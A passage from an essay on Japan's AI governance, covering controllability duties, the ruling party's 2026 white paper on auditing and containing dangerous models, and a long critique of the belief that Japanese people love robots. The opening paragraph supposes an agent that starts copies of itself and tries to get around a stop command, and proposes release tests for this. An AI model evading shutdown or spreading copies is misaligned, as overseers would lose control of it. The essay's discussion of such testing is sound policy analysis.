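Yoshinaga quotes the 2017 wording, under which developers "should pay attention to" controllability, and a company could satisfy that just by discussing it. The 2016 duty to ensure control is a better starting point, but it faces the old objection that nobody can promise to stop every system safely. Tests before release could help. A developer might have to show that operators can stop an agent halfway through a task, that any copies it has started also stop, and that it doesn't try to get around the command. If the agent failed, the developer would have to restrict its access until it passed.

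### AGI in the ruling party's white paper

The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0*, published in May 2026, treats AGI as something to prepare for. Its first chapter quotes Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder whom it credits with coining the term, as saying that current progress is "only the beginning of an enormous transformation". But most of the paper is about using AI agents throughout the economy and government as fast as possible, and AGI comes up again only in the chapter on trust.

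There, under a heading that includes the phrase "with an eye to the AGI era", the party asks MIC to lead an international discussion of when very powerful models that could threaten society should be audited, and how to contain a model that becomes a threat. This is much the same role the ministry had in 2016, when it brought controllability to the G7.

An audit done only after a developer has published a model for anyone to download comes too late to get the copies back. Even a test just before release may come too late if the developer has already let the model work inside its own systems for months. The party didn't propose a date or define containment, which could mean anything from cutting a model's network connection to shutting it down everywhere.

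The white paper's examples of danger are mainly cyberattacks, in which people use AI against other people. It cites Anthropic's November 2025 announcement that it had blocked an espionage operation carried out mostly by AI, and the company's Mythos model, which could find large numbers of unknown software flaws by itself. The party also expects malfunctioning agents to endanger lives, property and even national security, whereas Ataka in 2018 had treated misuse as the only problem.

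The party also wants lawmakers to start work on a law without waiting for a serious accident. It asks the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that ignore requests for information in bad faith, and to keep studying whether operators of especially important AI systems should have to report on their safety arrangements. These proposals do not bind the government.

The most practical of them concerns the AI Safety Institute, the government's technical body for testing AI. The party wants it to have more staff, secure funding and salaries high enough to attract experts from abroad, with the British institute as the benchmark. Japan can't audit a powerful model, or judge a developer's claim that it can stop one, without people who can run the tests.

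## Does a Japanese affinity for robots explain the principles?

A popular explanation for Japan's mild approach to AI is that Japanese people like robots. Shinto and Buddhism draw no sharp line between people and things, so a thinking machine does not seem unnatural. Children grow up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy, while many Western films show machines that revolt. In this account, Japanese people fear AI less, so the public puts little pressure on the government and officials can rely on voluntary principles.

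Each step in this explanation needs its own evidence. People could like robots for reasons unrelated to religion. They could also like robots and still want strict rules, just as most dog owners love their dogs and accept leash and rabies laws.

### Spirits in tools

Naho Kitano's *'Rinri'* (2006) gives the most careful version of the argument. Kitano, a researcher at Waseda University (not the Sony executive Hiroaki Kitano), starts from animism, the belief that objects and natural things have spirits. In premodern Japan, people often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of first use, when they believed the tool gained a spirit tied to its owner. Some people still take a worn-out tool to a temple or shrine for a ritual burning. In December 2005, the company Tmsuk took a humanoid robot to a shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the industry's success.

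Kitano then turns to *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which originally meant the reasonable way to keep order and harmony among people. A person behaves well by filling a place in a relationship. A robot can have a place too if its owner treats it properly, and people then expect it to behave well in return. Kitano claimed that people would accept robots more readily, which would make practical guidelines easier to prepare, but did not expect safety rules to mention spirits.

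Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, reached a wider audience with *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not* (2018). Ito drew on both Shinto and the history of slavery to explain the difference. Slave owners feared a revolt by the people they oppressed, and Ito wondered whether this fear now feeds the Western fear of robots. Japan never had slavery on an industrial scale. Ito also quoted Tezuka, who said that robots met "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance" in Japan.

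For *Robot and ukiyo-e* (2021), Osamu Sakura, who studies science and society, searched Google in English and Japanese for images of people and robots and sorted 100 results from each search. With the first set of keywords, the English search returned 39 images of a person and a robot facing each other and 12 of the two looking in the same direction, while the Japanese search returned 12 and 21. Traditional Japanese prints often show a mother and child looking at something together, so Sakura suggested that Japanese people see robots to some extent as fellows who can share their attention.

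The images clearly differ, but the interpretation of that difference is much less certain. Two figures who face each other may be friends, and half of the Japanese images showed a robot with no person. Sakura (2022) later suggested that Japanese culture could contribute distinctively to norms for living with robots and AI, but this proposal concerns future rules and does not explain the existing ones.

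Danit Gal's *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (2019) compares countries by whether they treat AI as a tool or as a partner. Gal finds that Japanese society is unusual in actively seeking and creating partner-like machines, but that the government's principles are moving towards treating AI as a tool.

### Who told the story, and why

Scholars call the supposed Japanese affinity for robots techno-animism. Makoto Kureha (2021), a philosopher at Osaka University, traced the word to a 1983 article by the anthropologist Takuji Okuno. The American anthropologist Anne Allison popularized it in a 2006 book on Japanese popular culture. Kureha identified three claims in the theory: that Japanese people see souls in machines and feel friendly towards them, that this attitude comes from a traditional view of nature, and that it makes Japan better suited to living with robots.

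Kureha doubts all three. Seeing a soul in a thing is different from liking it, since people get angry at televisions that don't work. People everywhere also see life in objects. In a 1944 experiment, viewers described simple geometric shapes as living creatures because of how the shapes moved.

Japan's history weakens the claim that its people have a special friendliness towards nature. Heavy logging threatened the country's forests twice before it industrialised, and people saved them for practical reasons, by limiting felling and planting trees. If the Japanese had no such friendliness, they could not have extended it to machines. They may still have believed in spirits, but not necessarily kindly ones. One scholar whom Kureha cites argues that whalers held memorial rites for whales out of awe and fear.

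Wright, in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, points to two other critics, the historian Yulia Frumer and the anthropologist Fabio Gygi. Frumer studied three Japanese robot builders, from Makoto Nishimura in the 1920s to Hiroshi Ishiguro today. Frumer thinks an interest in human emotion and thought drove their work, and that the ideas of their time influenced each of them more than an ancient belief did. The second of the three, Masahiro Mori, fits the popular story especially badly, because in 1970 he proposed the best-known theory of why robots are disturbing, the "uncanny valley", which describes the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost human.

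Gygi argues that tracing modern techno-animism to ancient animism repeats the government's attempt to brand Japan as a robot kingdom. The government had commercial reasons for this branding. According to Kitano, METI estimated in the 2000s that the robot industry could be worth 6.2 trillion yen by 2025. Robot builders have also promoted the cultural explanation. The Waseda engineer Atsuo Takanishi, whose laboratory worked with Tmsuk on the robot that went to the shrine, has credited Japan's religion and history for its humanoid robots.

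The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson thinks the robot industry also promotes conservative ideas about Japanese society. According to Kureha's summary of her book *Robo sapiens japanicus*, engineers tend to copy gender stereotypes into their robots without noticing. The city of Nanto gave Paro, a robot seal used in therapy, an entry in a family register, the official record of Japanese citizens and their relatives. Ito cites a similar honour for Astro Boy in another city as a sign of how readily Japan accepts robots. Robertson's example suggests a less flattering reading, because foreign residents can't have a family register of their own.

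In an interview with CaMP Anthropology, Robertson said that the people who build robots have a range of spiritual outlooks. When MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) interviewed Japanese researchers for earlier work, the researchers often gave Shinto as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in animism personally.

A story that helps to sell robots could still be true. Several researchers have therefore measured whether Japanese people really feel differently about them.

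### What people said, and how fast they reacted

*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries, including 135 from Japan. Respondents rated 14 statements about talking to robots, their effect on society and the idea of robots with emotions. Each rating was from 1 to 5, and a higher score meant a more negative attitude.

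Americans had the least negative attitudes overall. They averaged 1.49 on talking to robots, compared with 1.67 for the British, 1.75 for the Japanese and 2.10 for the Germans. Japan also had the third-lowest average on robots' effects on society. The Japanese had the most negative average on emotions, but only the difference from Germany was statistically significant. The study therefore contradicts the idea that Japan is uniquely fond of robots, but it doesn't show that the Japanese dislike them.

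The sample was far from typical of any country. About half of the respondents came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and were more positive than the rest. These fans made up 60 percent of the Japanese group but only 38 percent of the German one, so the comparison may overstate how positive Japanese people were relative to Germans. Bartneck and colleagues acknowledge funding from MIC, which means the ministry had funded evidence against the stereotype nine years before its first AI principles.

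People may also give the answer they think is expected of them, especially if they are told that their country loves robots. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman and colleagues therefore added a reaction-time test to their questionnaire. They compared 479 faculty members at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. Because 95 percent of the Japanese group were men, the fairest comparison is between the men in each group.

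In the questionnaire, people placed themselves on a scale from −3, a strong preference for people, to +3, a strong preference for robots. Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. The Japanese also felt slightly warmer towards robots, but both groups clearly preferred people.

In the reaction test, participants used two keys to sort words and silhouettes on a screen. Robots shared a key with pleasant words in one round and with unpleasant words in another. People sort faster when one key covers things they already associate, so the difference in speed gives a rough measure of those associations. Both groups linked pleasant words more strongly with humans than with robots, and by the same margin. In a similar test with pictures of weapons, both groups linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, and this association was stronger among the Americans.

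In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) found much the same pattern among 669 Japanese and Dutch people. The Japanese gave more positive answers about robots, but the reaction tests showed no difference between the two groups.

One possible reason is that Japanese respondents have absorbed the story of their country's love of robots and repeat it in questionnaires. Reaction tests can also mislead, because they can pick up associations from films or the news that a person does not endorse. For policy, the stated answers may matter more, because citizens and officials argue from the opinions they express. The Japanese lead in stated warmth therefore gives some support to the cultural explanation, but the lead is small and depends on the country chosen for comparison.

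In other studies that Kureha reviewed, Japanese and European students had similarly positive attitudes towards robots in general, but Japanese people had a stronger preference for humanoid ones. Japanese students were also more likely than Korean or American students to expect robots to have autonomy and emotions. Animism might encourage such expectations, but the expectations need not be comforting, given how the Japanese respondents in the 2007 survey felt about robots with emotions.

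All of these studies measured attitudes toward robots, while the principles mostly concern software. A person who enjoys a robot dog may still hate the idea of a program deciding who gets a loan. The Cabinet Office's 2019 survey was closer to the subject of the principles, and respondents' balance of hope and fear varied with the use.

### Animism in the official texts

The Social Principles contain no argument based on Shinto, Buddhism or the idea of friendly robots. The Cabinet Office text calls AI a "technologically advanced tool" and says that people must still decide what they are using it for. Its closest reference to partnership is a phrase about innovation in which "people evolve together with AI development". The council appealed to culture once, when it said that the balance between using and protecting personal data should reflect society's "cultural background and common understanding".

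The word "tool" is strong evidence against the idea that the council saw AI as a partner. It is weaker evidence against Kitano's theory, because that theory holds that tools are what acquire spirits and predicts that the rules would leave those spirits out.

A better test is to compare texts by some of the same people. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 ethical guidelines included a clause requiring AI itself to follow them "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". The society's announcement mentioned Astro Boy and the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, and its committee included a science-fiction novelist. Several of the society's experts also worked on MIC's guidelines, which, as Wright notes, have no such clause. Although these experts were familiar with the idea of AI as a member of society, the ministry's panel wrote principles for people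 and companies.

MIC's documents do have a warmer tone in places. The 2016 panel, for example, pictured AI networks as a butler or a friend. But the same panel wrote a scenario in which robots demand the vote, so its members could evidently imagine unfriendly machines too. Two of Wright's interviewees disagreed about whether Japanese thought lay behind the phrase "AI network society". The third, who had worked on the Social Principles, said the principles reflected no specifically Japanese values.

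The best evidence for a cultural influence is Hiroshi Nakagawa's remark, at the last meeting on the Social Principles, that the Japanese idea was to work with AI. That idea may have made it easier for the council to drop its clause on human intervention. But Hiroaki Kitano argued against the clause on grounds of performance, and his argument would apply equally in a country without Shinto. The European Commission's experts made much the same argument.

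Friendly fiction may have had a more indirect effect. A familiar, harmless character such as Doraemon, the cartoon robot that Yusuke Doi mentioned to the council, could have made long-term risk seem childish, even to people who had no warm feelings about AI. But the White House also gave superintelligence little weight in 2016, and many American films feature hostile robots, so a government can discount long-term risk without the influence of friendly ones.

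Four years after the Social Principles, government advisers did claim a cultural advantage. In 2023 the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* declared that Japan had "a high degree of affinity with generative AI". The council gave five reasons:

- a high level of research and technology
- "positive images of robots and AI"
- a sharp decline in the working population
- a strong need for digitalisation
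- sensitivity and creativity

The list shows that senior advisers believed the story or found it useful, but it comes too late to show what they thought in 2019. The AI Strategic Council used it to argue that Japan had great opportunities in AI, not that it needed fewer rules. The same paper calls for "guardrails", lists risks from cybercrime to unemployment, and suggests that Japan learn from other countries' work on outside certification and audits.

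### Explanations that don't depend on liking robots

The voluntary form of the 2019 principles hardly needs an explanation specific to Japan, because the European experts' guidelines of that year and the OECD principles were voluntary too. Japan and the European Union diverged later, when the EU passed a binding AI Act and Japan passed an act without penalties.

Japanese culture, including religion, also changes too slowly to explain why the official demand for controllability weakened between 2016 and 2019 and is stronger again in the current business guidelines. Companies' objections explain the softening in 2017 much better, because the minutes record them and the drafters responded to several.

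Some of the drafters wanted principles partly to calm public fears. Officials would have had little to reassure the Japanese public about if it had been as relaxed as the popular story suggests.

Ageing was the reason the drafters gave most openly for wanting AI, and a shrinking workforce was one of the five advantages listed in 2023. But ageing explains the hurry to adopt AI better than it explains the lack of penalties. Germany and Italy are ageing too, and both are subject to the EU's AI law, which has penalties.

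Employment practices may explain some of the affinity. Large Japanese companies that bought robots usually retrained their workers instead of dismissing them, as MacDorman and colleagues point out, so employees had less reason to see the machines as rivals. When Japan had about 70 percent of the world's robots, Miyanaga reported in *Popularity of Robots in Japan* that most analysts already attributed this large share to working conditions, and proposed tradition as an alternative. If working conditions are the right explanation, people's goodwill toward robots would fade once companies stopped protecting their jobs, whatever their religion.

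Evidence from outside AI also points to a Japanese habit of using soft law. The legal scholar Souichirou Kozuka, whom Wright cites, calls the Japanese approach "state-induced self-regulation" and finds it in other areas of science and technology. Affection for robots can't explain voluntary rules in fields that have no robots. It also didn't prevent strict rules for drones, which are a type of robot, after a public scare.

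These explanations can all be partly true. The labour shortage gave officials a reason to hurry, companies asked for light duties, and soft law was a familiar way to provide them. The cultural explanation adds little to this account, except perhaps a reason why more people did not object. To separate the four, researchers would need evidence of the following kinds:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
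|---|---|---|
| Affinity for robots | People who feel warmest towards robots want the lightest rules for AI, even at the same age and in the same kind of job | Warm feelings make no difference to the rules people want |
| Ageing and labour shortages | Ministries are most lenient about AI in short-staffed work such as elderly care | They are just as lenient where workers are plentiful |
| Industrial interests | Drafts become weaker after companies object, and on the points they raised | Drafts become weaker before companies comment, or on points they left alone |
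| Habits of soft law | Ministries start with voluntary rules for most new technologies | They choose binding rules for new technologies with similar risks |

Researchers could begin with the drafts, minutes and public comments, since officials published many of them. For the first row they would need a new survey, because the attitude studies asked people how they felt about robots but not what the law should require. It could ask the same people whether they would enjoy living with a robot, and whether the government should fine a company if its staff could not switch off its AI system.
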